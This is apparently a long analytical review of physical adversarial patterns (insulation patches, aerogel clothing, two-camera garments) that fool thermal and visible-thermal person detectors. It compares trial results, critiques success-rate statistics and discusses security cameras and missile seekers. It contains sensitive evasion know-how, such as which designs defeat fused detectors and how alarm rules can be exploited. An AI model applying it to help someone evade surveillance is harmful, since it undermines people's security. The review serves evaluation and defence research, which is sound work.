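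According to the abstract, KGAT also improves accuracy on clean images, which is true compared with other adversarial training but not with ordinary training. In all 14 combinations, SALC with KGAT scored between 1.9 and 7.7 points lower on clean images than ordinary training. Only SSD, combined with KGAT and a modified network design called RobustDet, exceeded its clean score under ordinary training, by half a point at most. An operator would therefore miss a few more ordinary pedestrians in return for better resistance to a possible attack.

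On M3FD, YOLOv8 scored higher after SALC with KGAT than after ordinary training when images had added random noise (60.7% against 51.7%), but lower when they were blurred (52.4% against 57.3%).

These attacks change pixels in a stored image by amounts a person would barely notice. Zhao and colleagues tested one attack meant for the physical world, an insulation patch from their own university, but only in software. On FLIR-ADAS images, with YOLOv8, the patch had an ASR of 71.39% after SALC and 65.63% after SALC with KGAT. AP rose from 25.62% to 35.61%. Nearly two thirds of the people still went undetected, about the same result as simple adversarial training achieved on YOLOv3 in 2023.

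This modest result is to be expected, because the network was trained on changes of up to 8 grey levels, whereas insulation can darken part of a body by more than 100. Insulation can also reverse the order that KGAT relies on. If material with a grey value of 60 covers 40% of a person whose average was 170, the new average is 126, and the person is now darker than a car at 140. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large hot objects in front of a target, or extreme air temperatures, limit the method in a similar way.

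PGD normally uses the gradients of the network under attack, so the pixel tests represent an attacker who has access to the retrained detector. In the published method for the insulation patch, each patch is also designed using the detector it attacks. If Zhao and colleagues followed this method, the 65.63% is also an adaptive result, but they don't say whether they did. They report no trial with a person wearing a patch in front of a camera.

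### Why a second camera should help

An RGB-T detector combines a visible-light image with a thermal one. Early-fusion detectors merge the two images before analysing them, mid-fusion detectors merge the features that the network extracts from each, and late-fusion detectors merge the boxes and scores predicted from each. An operator can also run two independent detectors and raise an alarm if either detects a person.

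A detector that uses both a visible-light and an infrared camera should be harder to fool. A printed pattern barely shows up in infrared, and a heat pattern under a coat doesn't show up in visible light, so someone who prepares for one camera is still visible to the other.

*Multispectral Invisible Coating* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2023) measured how much a second camera helps. The researchers work at KAIST, a South Korean university, and two of the country's defence agencies funded the study. They attacked a mid-fusion detector based on Faster R-CNN. They optimised one pattern for visible light, one for infrared and a pair for both, then pasted them onto people in stored images.

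| Pattern | AP, surveillance images | AP, driving images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 76.3% |
| Visible only | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Thermal only | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Both | 12.1% | 19.5% |

On the surveillance images, the two patterns lowered AP by 11.2 and 13.5 points when used alone, and by 82.3 points when used together. The detector could make up for the loss of one source but not of both. A second camera therefore protects the detector well only if the attacker doesn't know about it or can't produce a pattern for both cameras.

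Half of the surveillance images were taken at night, but Kim and colleagues give no separate results for them. The visible camera contributes less in the dark, so a thermal pattern alone might reduce detection more at night than it does on average.

### Patterns for both cameras

Chinese and South Korean researchers have found several ways to make such patterns. The Beihang group used a single piece of white aerogel whose outline shows up in both images. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* describes an evolutionary search that has to keep the two effects in balance. The Beihang researchers define progress against each detector as

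(original score − current score) / (original score − threshold)

and rate a shape by whichever progress is smaller. Suppose both scores start at 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. A shape that lowers the visible score to 0.4 and the thermal score to 0.8 has made progress of 1.25 and 0.25, so it counts as 0.25. A shape that lowers both to 0.7 counts as 0.5 and survives, although it hasn't yet fooled either detector.

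The patch reached an attack success rate of 73.33% against a pair of YOLOv3 detectors and 69.17% against a pair of Faster R-CNNs. Both figures are consistent with a test on 120 images. The stated goal is to push both detectors' scores below the threshold, which is the right standard if an operator raises an alarm when either detector responds. But the two detectors worked separately, so the study does not show whether the patch would work against a detector that merges the images.

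Hu and Shi avoided the problem of balance by optimising a cold patch first and a printed poster second, then fixing the patch behind the poster. Kim and colleagues put transparent, low-emissivity films over a printed pattern, so the print showed through while the films formed a thermal pattern on top. They filmed a suit made this way in 30 videos, with the wearer turning around at 6.5 metres and standing 6 to 12 metres away. They report success from several angles, but they did not test a random suit for comparison in the physical trial.

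In 2026 the Tsinghua group criticised the films for blocking about 30% of the light and dulling the print. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues instead divide the clothing into cells of either printed fabric, whose colour can be optimised, or aluminium film, whose colour and thermal grey value are fixed.

This complicates the optimisation, because the best colour for a cell is irrelevant if the cell turns out to be metal. Treating a cell as half fabric and half metal during the search gives misleading colours. In each round, the group therefore selects cells at random, temporarily fixes their material and adjusts only their colours. In the remaining cells, the optimiser keeps the colours fixed and reconsiders the material. The selection changes every round, so every cell has both its colour and its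 material adjusted. This step raised the digital ASR against the thermal YOLOv11 detector from 46.4% to 99.4%.

The group then filmed five volunteers wearing the clothing indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. They collected 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos. The table gives the ASR at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Beihang patch | Optimised clothing |
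|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Mid-fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible image | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal image | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern made practically no difference, so nearly all of the effect comes from the optimised arrangement. The effect of optimisation is clearer here than in the aerogel trials, where random insulation alone lowered the detector's score by many points. The comparison with the Beihang patch is less fair, because that patch works only from the front and the cameras filmed from all sides.

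The three fusion detectors missed the wearer more often than either single-camera detector. Fusion may not be the cause, because these detectors also missed more people in ordinary clothes and differ from YOLOv11 in other ways. But the trial provides no evidence that merging the images protects against a pattern made for both cameras.

Two detectors run separately may do better than the average ASR of 71.0% suggests, because that average counts each YOLOv11 result on its own. If an alarm goes off when either detector finds the wearer, the wearer escapes only when both miss. The detectors missed the wearer in 61.2% and 64.4% of the images, so both could miss in 26% to 61% of them, depending on how often they fail together, or in 39% if they failed independently.

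The group also tested eight defences, including adversarial training, JPEG compression and three methods for finding or removing patches. The attack success rate stayed at 70% or more against each one. They don't report redesigning the clothing for any of these defences, so an attacker who knew about them might succeed more often.

The transfer tests show, as with the 2026 coat, that designing a pattern for several types of detector at once largely makes up for not knowing which one the target system uses. In software, patterns designed on only one of the three fusion detectors fooled the YOLOv11 pair in at most 1.0% of cases, though they fooled another independent pair, based on Deformable DETR, in 49% to 92%. When the group included YOLOv11 in the ensemble, the ASR against it rose to 96.2%. The same ensemble pattern had an ASR of 76.4% to 99.0% against four detection systems that the group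 had not used in the design.

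## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

Comparisons within each trial deserve more trust than the reported success rates themselves. If the same people wear an optimised pattern and a random one in front of the same camera, and the detector misses the optimised pattern far more often, the design very probably works on that detector. The exact rate depends on the confidence threshold, the people filmed and how the researchers scored the footage, so a pattern with an ASR of 95% in one paper may be no better than one with 80% in another.

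### The trials side by side

The table compares twelve physical trials. Percentages are ASRs, and figures in brackets are for the random or blank version. The table also lists the confidence threshold and camera resolution where known.

| Design | Detector | Filmed | Range and angles | Random or blank version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, 2021 | YOLOv3 | Several people, 384 × 288 pixels | 3–15 m, up to 45° to either side | Blank board | AP drop of 34.5 points (14.9) |
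| Aerogel clothing, 2022 | YOLOv3 | 5 people, 640 × 480 pixels | 3, 5 and 7 m, full turn | Random aerogel | AP drop of 64.6 points (28.3) |
| Single insulation patch, 2023 | YOLOv3 | 1 person | 4 and 6 m, up to 30° | None | 94.7% from the front at 4 m, threshold 0.5 |
| Hot and cold blocks, 2023 | YOLOv3 | People | 3.8–8.6 m; front, side and back | None | 87% |
| Cold grid, 2024 | YOLOv3 | People | 6–11 m, 12 directions | None | 92% |
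| Car stickers, 2024 | Faster R-CNN | 2 cars | Distance not stated, camera 1–2 m high | Random stickers | 91.5% (6.2%), threshold 0.6 |
| Heat-pump board, 2025 | YOLOv5 | 1 person, 160 × 120 pixels | 1–5 m, up to 30° | None | 96.1% at 2 m, about 42% at 5 m |
| Aerogel coat, 2026 | YOLOv9 | 8 people | 3, 5 and 7 m, full turn | Random aerogel | 80.1% indoors (26.5%), threshold 0.7 |
| Two-camera clothing, 2026 | YOLOv11, thermal image only | 5 people | 2–15 m, all sides | Random pattern | 64.4% (9.7%), threshold 0.6 |
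| Fourier patch, 2026 | YOLOv3 | People, camera not stated | 15–45 m, head-on walk | None | 31% at 15–25 m, 100% at 35–45 m, threshold 0.5 |
| Switchable emissivity patch, 2026 | YOLOv5 | People | Field and city | None, but two patterns compared | 82% in the field, 56% in the city, threshold 0.3 |
| Universal cold pattern, 2026 | YOLOv3 | People | Up to 8.4 m | None | 92.6% |

Only five of the twelve trials tested a random or blank version of the design. In those five, that version had between 7% (the car stickers) and 44% (the aerogel clothing) of the optimised design's effect. This range is too wide to give a useful estimate for the other seven trials. For the hot and cold blocks, it would put the attack success rate of randomly placed pastes anywhere from 6% to 38%, and the true figure could lie outside that range.

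Cost is unlikely to explain the missing controls. The Tsinghua group's aerogel clothing cost less than 50 dollars to make, and Zhu and colleagues made random and fully insulated versions in the same size for comparison. A control for the pastes would only have required sticking the same pastes in different places.

The cameras also differ. The one used to film the aerogel clothing has 16 times as many pixels as the one used to film the heat-pump board, whose attack success rate fell steeply with distance.

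### One film, several success rates

Suppose a camera takes ten frames of a person in a patterned coat, and the detector gives the person these scores:

0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.66, 0.75

With the same coat, film and network, the attack success rate (ASR) changes with the detector's threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector misses the person in two of the ten frames, so the ASR is 20%. It rises to 60% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.7.

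In physical tests by Yong and colleagues, the attack success rate also depended on the threshold. With a shaking camera, their patch had a success rate of 11% at a threshold of 0.3, 48% at 0.5 and 78% at 0.7. With a moving person, the rates were 12%, 74% and 98%. Reporting only the moving-person result at 0.7 would make the attack look nearly perfect.

The thresholds in the table range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the 82% for the switchable patch in the field was measured against a stricter standard than the 80% for the aerogel coat. Using equal thresholds would not make the comparison fair, because networks distribute their scores differently, and 0.5 may be cautious for one and lax for another. It would be fairer to set each detector to produce the same number of false alarms on attack-free footage, and then count the misses.

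AP does not require choosing a confidence threshold, but it measures something different from the success rate. For example, two coats might each be filmed in ten frames, with one person per frame and no false boxes. Coat A lowers every score from 0.9 to 0.45. Coat B removes the detector's box in five frames and leaves the score at 0.9 in the other five.

| | ASR at 0.5 | ASR at 0.4 | AP drop |
|---|---|---|---|
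| Coat A | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Coat B | 50% | 50% | 50 points |

Coat A is better by ASR at the usual threshold, but coat B is better by AP. An operator could defeat coat A by lowering the threshold slightly, while no threshold would help in the frames where coat B works. Rankings that mix the two measures are therefore meaningless, such as one that places the aerogel clothing's 64.6 points below the grid's 92%.

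Yong and colleagues' patch-size tests show the same difference on a real detector. When they enlarged the area allowed for the patch from 60% of the height and width of the person's box to the whole box, the average fall in the confidence score rose only from 0.72 to 0.78, while the AP drop rose from 8 to 25 points.

Researchers can also calculate AP in different ways. According to Yong and colleagues, earlier studies often discarded all boxes scoring below about 0.5 before drawing the precision-recall curve. In the ten-frame example, the full curve gives an AP of 100%, because every box is correct. If boxes below 0.5 are discarded, recall stops at 40% and AP is 40%. The 60-point AP drop is then the same measurement as the ASR at 0.5. AP drops from two papers are comparable only if both used the same score cutoff.

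### What counts as the right answer?

To score a detector, researchers need to know where the people are in each image. They can draw boxes around them by hand or use the detector's own output on the unaltered images, as Zhu and colleagues did in the software tests of the bulb board and the aerogel clothing. Neither paper explains this choice, but using the detector's output is quick and isolates the change that the pattern causes.

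It also hides the detector's own mistakes. Before any attack, the YOLOv3 networks in these two studies had an AP of only about 85% on the test images when scored against human labels.

A paper could correctly report the same attack's success as 60%, 66% or 51 percentage points, depending on what it measures. Suppose a set of images contains 100 people, and the detector finds 85 of them without the pattern and 34 of those 85 with it. Compared with its own earlier output, the detector misses 51 of 85 people, or 60%. Compared with human labels, it misses 66 of 100, but it already missed 15 of them without the pattern. The pattern therefore raises the miss rate by 51 percentage points.

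When the detector's own output is used as the ground truth, its false alarms also distort the success rate. If the network mistakes a warm air vent for a person, the vent is labeled as a person. A pattern on somebody's chest doesn't affect the vent, so the detector keeps finding it and the attack looks slightly weaker than it is.

Zhu and colleagues labelled the frames from the physical trial of the aerogel clothing by hand, so the digital AP drop of 87.7 points and the physical drop of 64.6 were measured against different ground-truth labels. Most of this 23-point gap must have a cause other than the labels, because people in ordinary clothes lowered AP by only 4.0 points in the physical trial.

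A more general correction comes from Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Review of physical adversarial attacks against visual deep learning models*, a Chinese review of 114 papers on attacks in visible light, infrared and other kinds of imaging. They define the success rate as

ASR = 1 − R_adv / R

where R is the share of targets found without the attack and R_adv the share found with it. For the 100 people above, this gives 1 − 0.34/0.85, or 60%. Applied to the 2026 aerogel coat, with ordinary coats as the baseline, it lowers the indoor rate from 80.1% to 78.6%. The correction is small because YOLOv9 rarely missed people in ordinary coats at those distances. It would matter more for a distant person or a poor detector.

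### Nine hundred frames, five people

The trials report hundreds or thousands of frames, which suggests great precision. If 900 independent frames give an ASR of 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 900) = 0.026

or about 3 points either way. But frames from the same video are far from independent. The camera in the bulb-board trial recorded 30 frames per second, and a person walking at an ordinary pace moves less than 5 centimetres between two of them. If the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss the person in the next.

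The aerogel clothing trial was better in this respect, because Zhu and colleagues kept only three frames per second. Even so, their 900 frames per garment come from five minutes of film showing five people. Body shape, gait and the way the cloth hangs change little across the frames of any one person.

The following calculation is an illustration, since the main paper gives no separate rates for each volunteer. Suppose the five volunteers have an average ASR of 80%, and their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. For an average of five people, the margin of error is

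2.78 × 15 / √5 = 18.6

or about 19 points either way, where 2.78 is the multiplier that statisticians use in place of 1.96 for a sample of five. The true average for people in general could then be anywhere from 61% to 99%. Filming the same five people for an hour would hardly narrow this range, but filming twelve people would cut the margin to about 10 points. In a trial with a single wearer, such as the one for Beihang's insulation patch, nobody can estimate this variation at all.

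The comparison between garments is more reliable. Zhu and colleagues had each volunteer wear all four outfits in the same position, so a person who is unusually easy to detect affects the results for every outfit. If the optimised pattern's advantage over the random one varied by only 5 points from person to person, the margin of error for the average advantage would be about 6 points. The 36-point AP gap between the optimised and random clothing is therefore fairly strong evidence even with five volunteers, although the 64.6-point figure itself is uncertain.

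Results for single angles and distances are less certain. In the aerogel clothing trial, the attack success rate at each angle or distance comes from 100 frames. At a rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points even if the frames were independent. The large fall in success beyond 7 metres is believable, but small differences between neighbouring angles may be due to chance.

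### Why some attacks do better outside the computer

All three early Tsinghua designs did worse as physical patches than in simulation, as expected, because a real patch bends, slips and changes temperature. But the patch from the Army Engineering University in Nanjing did better, with an average attack success rate of 75% in software and between 84.5% and 98.5% in the physical conditions its designers reported.

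Selection is one likely reason the physical success rate is higher than the digital one. In the Beihang method, on which the Nanjing patch builds, the software designs a separate patch for each stored image. Researchers are unlikely to cut out a patch that has just failed in software, so the physical trial probably leaves out the failures that lowered the digital average. Selection may also explain why the hot and cold blocks had an ASR of 49% in software but 87% on real people.

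As with the cold pastes, the stored street images are probably harder to attack than the researchers' own films. The Nanjing average may also combine results from easy and difficult detectors, since the weakest result was against DETR. A patch with an ASR of 95% on one network, 85% on another and 45% on a third has an average of 75%, but a physical trial on the first network alone could easily reach 95%.

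The high physical success rates therefore don't show that the patch works better in reality than in simulation, though they may well be accurate for the person, room and detector in the trial. To measure how much effectiveness the patch loses outside simulation, its designers would have to test the same patch on the same detector in both settings, using stored images that resemble the filmed scene.

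### The same detector and the same streets

Seven of the twelve trials in the table used YOLOv3, a 2018 detector. Zhu and colleagues chose it for the bulb board because of a 2020 comparison by Mate Kristo, Marina Ivasic-Kos and Miran Pobar. They retrained several detectors on thermal film shot at night in clear weather, rain and fog, and found that YOLOv3 was much faster than the others and about as accurate as the best. That was a good reason in 2021, and later teams had another, since using a familiar detector makes it easier to compare a new attack with old ones.

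An attack's effect on YOLOv3 doesn't reliably predict its effect on other networks, which can be weaker or stronger. The early Tsinghua patterns did much worse on detectors they were not designed for. Yong and colleagues designed a new patch for each detector and found that AP barely fell on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 but collapsed on RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. They conclude that the small AP drop is peculiar to the YOLO family.

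Researchers also attack a network they have retrained themselves, not a commercial product. For the bulb board, Zhu and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on only 710 thermal images. Its AP was 99% on those images and 85% on 301 others, a sign that it had partly memorised its training data. For the aerogel clothing, the group used 7,873 training images, and the AP on the test images was still 85%. A security company might have far more footage of the places its cameras cover, and a detector trained on that footage could be harder to fool, but none of the trials in the table tested this.

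All those training images came from FLIR's Californian street scenes, which are free, already labelled and numerous enough to train a network. FLIR took them from a car between November and May. A camera on a car captures pedestrians roughly from the front, whereas a security camera is often mounted above them on a wall or pole.

The bulb-board study narrowed the data further, keeping only images with people more than 120 pixels tall. With FLIR's camera, an adult appears that tall only within about 12 metres. The detector was therefore trained mainly on images of nearby people, and the researchers tested the board at similar distances.

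The training and test images may also overlap. FLIR took many of its pictures from short videos and one continuous 144-second clip. If neighbouring frames were split between the two sets, a pattern could do well on the test set partly because it was trained on images of the same pedestrians. The main papers on the bulb board and the aerogel clothing don't explain how the group divided the images. The large gap between the training and test AP suggests that the two sets were at least not near-copies.

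More recent studies have tested attacks more broadly. Software tests of the universal cold pattern covered five data sets and nine detectors, and the 2026 clothing trials used newer networks. But the physical trial of the cold pattern used the older YOLOv3.

### Testing a rival's design

Researchers usually compare a new attack with older ones. They can copy the older results from the original papers or run the older methods themselves, and both approaches have problems.

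Wei and colleagues at Beihang seem to have copied the Tsinghua group's results into their comparison. They list YOLOv3's AP as 12.30% against the aerogel clothing and 35.88% against the bulb board, which are exactly 100 minus the drops of 87.70 and 64.12 points that the Tsinghua group had published. If so, those results came from different images and a different copy of YOLOv3 than Beihang's own 12.05%, and its lead of a quarter of a point is meaningless.

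Li, Wan and colleagues at Xidian rebuilt three older attacks in software and tested them on YOLOv5. All three did worse than in the original studies. The table gives the detector's average precision (AP) under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | AP in the inventors' test | AP in the Xidian test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulbs | 35.9% (YOLOv3) | 84.4% |
| Aerogel pattern | 12.3% (YOLOv3) | 64.1% |
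| Warm and cold pastes | 43.0% (YOLOv5) | 53.7% |

The change of detector may explain much of the difference in the top two rows. It can't explain the difference for the pastes, because both teams used YOLOv5 and a similar selection of images. Ten points is perhaps a reasonable guess at how much a result can shift when another team repeats it in software, although one case is weak evidence.

Yong and colleagues describe their re-runs of the older attacks in unusual detail. They took the main settings from the original papers and the rest from published code, where it was available. They also gave one rival attack a more detailed outline to give it a better chance of success. Even so, a neutral tester or the inventors themselves might have obtained better results with the older attacks.

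Two Chengdu papers repeated the physical tests of the warm and cold pastes and reported average attack success rates of 64.8% and 51.6%. This is the closest these studies come to an independent physical replication. The pastes still worked when a different team tested them, but both papers promoted a competing attack and Chengyin Hu worked on both, so they aren't two fully separate checks.

A more convincing replication would come from researchers with no attack of their own to promote. They would make one garment from a published pattern and another from a random pattern, then film new volunteers wearing each with a different camera from the one used in the original study. This should be feasible because several teams, including Yong and colleagues, have released their code.

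### Proposals for a common standard

Yong and colleagues propose that researchers report a curve of the attack success rate (ASR) at every confidence threshold, together with the drop in average precision (AP) calculated from the full precision-recall curve. They argue that operators adjust the threshold in practice, so an attack that works at only one setting is fragile. The AP drop helps show whether the correct boxes still rank above the false ones.

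This would solve the problem of the convenient threshold and reveal the difference between coat A and coat B. It would not solve the other problems, because the proposal doesn't call for a random version of the pattern, a minimum number of wearers or the miss rate for people without a patch. In their own physical trial, Yong and colleagues report the ASR at three thresholds instead of a full curve, and they don't report the AP drop or the number of frames.

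Peng and colleagues point out that some physical attacks, such as painting a whole vehicle, are expensive to make, so researchers can rarely compare several of them in the same surroundings. Large changes in the weather are also hard to arrange. Both problems apply to thermal attacks, which depend on the weather more than printed patterns do.

The review describes simulators in which every attack could be tested in the same scene, including CARLA, a virtual city for self-driving research. Peng and colleagues regard such tests as a supplement to physical trials, because nobody can fully measure or remove the difference between the simulation and the real place. For thermal attacks, a simulator would also have to reproduce heat and reflected radiation, but the only sensors the review lists for CARLA are colour cameras, depth cameras and lidar.

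Research on visible-light attacks suggests that a shared test would lower some published success rates. The review cites REAP, a 2023 benchmark by Nabeel Hingun and colleagues that places patches on road signs in 14,651 street images and adjusts each patch to the camera angle and lighting. Existing patch attacks performed poorly on it, and Hingun's team concluded that earlier software tests had not reflected real conditions closely enough.

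## What do the trials say about night surveillance and missile seekers?

The trials are fair evidence about security cameras that cover a doorway, corridor or small yard, where people pass within about 15 metres. They are weak evidence about cameras that cover a long fence, and almost no direct evidence about missile seekers. A seeker tracks its target as the image grows from a single pixel to the full frame, often in a different waveband from the cameras in the trials. Chinese researchers who work on seekers mostly publish tests against flares and other battlefield interference, not optimised patterns.

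### How large does a person appear?

A pattern's details can only affect a detector if the camera resolves them. If a camera has W pixels across a field of view φ, an object of height H at distance D covers about

h = W · H / [2D · tan(φ/2)]

pixels. For 640 pixels and 45 degrees, the figures for the FLIR street scenes, this comes to 773 × H/D.

| Distance | Height of a 1.7 m person | Width of a 10 cm square |
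|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 263 pixels | 15 pixels |
| 15 m | 88 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 45 m | 29 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| 100 m | 13 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| 300 m | 4 pixels | 0.3 pixels |

Nearly all the trials with people took place at the distances in the first two rows. The main exception is a trial in which Yong and colleagues filmed a foil-faced patch from up to 45 metres away. At 100 metres, a 10-centimetre square is smaller than a pixel, so the camera blends it with whatever is next to it.

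Many detectors also shrink the picture before processing it. With YOLOv3's 416-pixel input, the 88 pixels become 57 and the 4 become 3. The cells in the finest of its three grids are 8 pixels wide. At 300 metres with this lens, the detector might well miss a person in ordinary clothes, so a trial at that distance would be a poor test of a pattern.

With a longer lens that has a 6-degree field of view, the same sensor would show a person 88 pixels tall at about 119 metres and 35 pixels tall at 300 metres. The short-range trials therefore resemble some long-range surveillance in pixel count, but the same patch may not produce the same results at long range. Haze and shimmering air blur a distant figure, and the longer lens magnifies every camera movement about eight times. Shaking the camera halved the success rate of Yong and colleagues' patch at 20 metres.

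A short-range trial can also be informative about longer distances if the camera has few pixels. The Xidian heat-pump board lost more than half its effect by 5 metres, but the camera's image was only 160 pixels wide. If that camera also had a 45-degree field of view, a person at 5 metres spanned as many pixels as a person at 20 metres would on the 640-pixel camera.

### From missed frames to missed intruders

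The operator of a security camera wants to know whether somebody got past without raising an alarm, but the trials report how many frames the detector missed. An ASR of 80% could mean that the detector never found four of the five wearers, or that it found each wearer in one frame out of five. Four people would get past the camera in the first case and probably none in the second.

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 11 seconds to cover 15 metres. A camera recording 30 frames per second captures about 320 frames in that time. If the detector misses the person in 80% of those frames, it still finds the person in about 64.

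What happens next depends on the alarm rule. Suppose the software checks ten frames, far enough apart for the results to be independent:

| ASR per frame | Alarm after any detection | Alarm after at least three detections |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 32% |
| 95% | 40% | 1% |

The last two columns give the chance of an alarm. Waiting for three detections suppresses brief false alarms but makes the attack much more effective. These figures are only an illustration, because real frames are not independent, but they show that the difference between an ASR of 80% and one of 95% can matter more than it seems.

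Missing a person in one frame matters less if the system also uses tracking software. Once the software has found somebody, it can look for the same shape near the last position without deciding again whether the shape is a person. A distinctive cold shape on the chest could make its wearer easier to follow. Hou and Zhao's (2026) infrared tracking study, *基于多特征融合的红外目标跟踪方法研究*, combines features from a neural network with a hand-designed measure of edge directions and reports results on two public collections of thermal video. Its abstract does not mention adversarial patterns.

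A tracker still needs a first detection, which may come before the pattern has any effect. The Tsinghua group's 2026 coat worked well up to 8 metres but quickly lost its effect beyond that. A camera that can detect people at 15 metres might start tracking the wearer there and keep the track as the wearer comes closer. The single-frame trials don't test this.

Human operators would probably notice most of the patterns if they looked. Blocks placed under clothing, as Hu and colleagues suggest, are still visible to a guard at a thermal monitor. The altered images in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems* (Osahor and Nasrabadi, 2021) fool a network, but an expert can still recognise the targets. In a control room with dozens of screens, however, a guard may look at a picture only after the software raises an alarm. None of the twelve physical trials compared above reports a test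 with guards, so we don't know how often they would notice the patterns.

The results justify testing the installed detector against such patterns at a small site with a fixed camera and an automatic alarm, but they are not a good estimate of how many intruders the detector would miss.

### What does an imaging seeker do?

Lu, Liang and Jia (2021), in *Study on intelligent counter-countermeasures of infrared imaging air-to-air missiles*, describe the seeker as a chain of four systems. The first collects infrared radiation on a sensor, and the second turns the sensor's output into a picture and finds the target in it. The third keeps the seeker pointed at the target and isolates it from the missile's movements. The fourth produces the signal that steers the missile. All three researchers work at the China Airborne Missile Academy in Luoyang, which develops air-to-air missiles.

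During tracking, the software measures how far the target is from the centre of the picture:

uₓ = k(x − x₀) and uᵧ = k(y − y₀)

Here (x, y) is the target's position, (x₀, y₀) is the centre, and k is a constant. If the centre is at pixel 64 and the target is at pixel 70, the horizontal error is 6k, and the seeker turns to reduce it. The missile then steers according to how fast the line of sight to the target rotates. In the method Lu and colleagues use as an example, the software tracks the target inside a small window called a gate, without having to find and classify every object in the whole picture each time.

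Lu and colleagues divide the seeker's approach to the target into four stages. At first the target covers one pixel and almost disappears in the noise. It then becomes a blurred spot of several to several dozen pixels, then a shape with a recognisable outline, and finally an image that fills the field of view.

A seeker might, for illustration, have 128 pixels across a 3-degree field of view. A 15-metre aircraft seen from the side would cover about 5 pixels at 7 kilometres and 52 at 700 metres, and would fill the width of the picture at about 290 metres. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the approach from 7 kilometres to 290 metres would take about 11 seconds. The target's apparent size changes so much during the approach that a result at one size isn't enough. When the target covers only one pixel, a pattern has no visible shape and can only change the target's total brightness.

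The Tsinghua bulb board also had to work at different sizes. With the 45-degree lens, a person walking from 15 metres to 3 metres would grow from 88 pixels to 438, about fivefold, in 9 seconds, so rapid growth is not unique to seekers. But the board never had to work on a target of only 5 pixels, and the researchers scored single frames rather than whether a tracker kept its target.

### Different sensors

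The cameras in the trials record long-wave infrared, but many missile seekers use mid-wave infrared, from 3 to 5 micrometres. *Review of intelligent technology in infrared imaging tracking systems* (Yu, Li and Xie, 2025) shows this in a table of 24 weapons from several countries. Two of its authors belong to a PLA unit in Beijing and one to Northwestern Polytechnical University. For two air-to-air missiles, the American AIM-9X and the British ASRAAM, the table lists a mid-wave sensor with 128 × 128 pixels, a twentieth as many as a 640 × 512 camera has. Several air-to-ground missiles in the table have sensors with 256 × 256 pixels.

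The waveband affects the contrast of any heat pattern. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, a black surface at 20 °C emits about 19% less than one at 33 °C. At 4 micrometres, it emits about 41% less, so insulated clothing could stand out more from skin in mid-wave infrared. During the day, reflected sunlight is stronger in that band than at longer wavelengths and could change the pattern. A material's emissivity may also differ between the two bands. An optimiser that uses only long-wave images doesn't account for these differences.

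Most high-sensitivity mid-wave sensors need a cooler, because their own heat would otherwise add too much noise. They can take short, sharp exposures, while uncooled sensors in cheap thermal cameras react more slowly and blur fast movement. A cooled seeker may therefore resolve fine structure that the cameras in the trials would have blurred, but it may also lose that structure because it has fewer pixels.

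Some missile seekers, like security cameras, have uncooled infrared sensors. Yu and colleagues list one for the French MMP anti-tank missile, and Chen, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Research on application technology of advanced photoelectric seeker*, name the Israeli Spike NLOS as another example. Such a seeker looking at a vehicle is much closer to the published trials than an air-to-air missile chasing a jet. Even so, *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* presents its real-car trial as a test for automated driving, and the cars were in car parks.

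Other seekers compare two wavebands. Yu and colleagues list dual-band sensors for the Israeli Python-5 and the Norwegian NSM, among others. *Research status and prospects of infrared multi-band imaging terminal guidance technology*, a Chinese review, says that one band is no longer enough to recognise targets in a complex battlefield. The attacks on combined visible and thermal cameras suggest that adding a second source of information doesn't automatically protect a detector, but those attacks weren't tested on sensors that use two infrared bands.

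An imaging seeker doesn't necessarily run a neural network. Yu and colleagues rate the "level of intelligence" of the 24 weapons as weak for twelve, general for eight and strong for three, with no rating for one, but their table doesn't describe the weapons' software. An attack optimised to lower a neural network's confidence score may affect a seeker that compares brightness, size and movement by fixed rules quite differently.

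### What Chinese seeker studies test

The Chinese term in these studies usually translates as "anti-interference" or "anti-jamming". In their review, Lu and colleagues divide interference into natural and artificial kinds. Natural interference comes from the sun, clouds and the ground. Artificial interference includes flares and other decoys that imitate the aircraft, lasers that dazzle or damage the sensor, and smoke or low-emission coatings that hide the target. They do not discuss patterns designed to fool a neural network.

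Its timing partly explains the omission, since the journal received the manuscript in June 2020, seven months before the bulb-board paper by Zhu and colleagues appeared. Lu and colleagues only proposed designing a deep-learning network for infrared scenes. They noted that researchers had tested detectors such as YOLO and R-CNN mainly on everyday objects in visible light, with few look-alikes or hidden targets. Their abstract reports good results from partial simulations of their six proposed methods, but the article gives no figures for these results.

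Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022) give figures in *Anti-interference recognition method of aerial infrared targets*. Their study, from the same missile academy and Northwestern Polytechnical University, tests whether software can distinguish an aircraft from the decoys it releases. The researchers avoided using a deep neural network, arguing that it needs a lot of training data, is hard to explain and demands too much computing power to run in real time on the hardware.

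Their software instead separates the picture into connected regions and measures 17 features of each. Seven are simple quantities such as area, perimeter, roundness and average grey value. The other ten are Fourier descriptors, which summarise an outline with the same kind of mathematics that Yong and colleagues use to draw their patch. A Bayesian network, a table-based model of how likely the features are to occur together, then chooses between aircraft and decoy:

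C* = the class C with the largest value of P(C) · ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢₜ | parents of Xᵢₜ, C)

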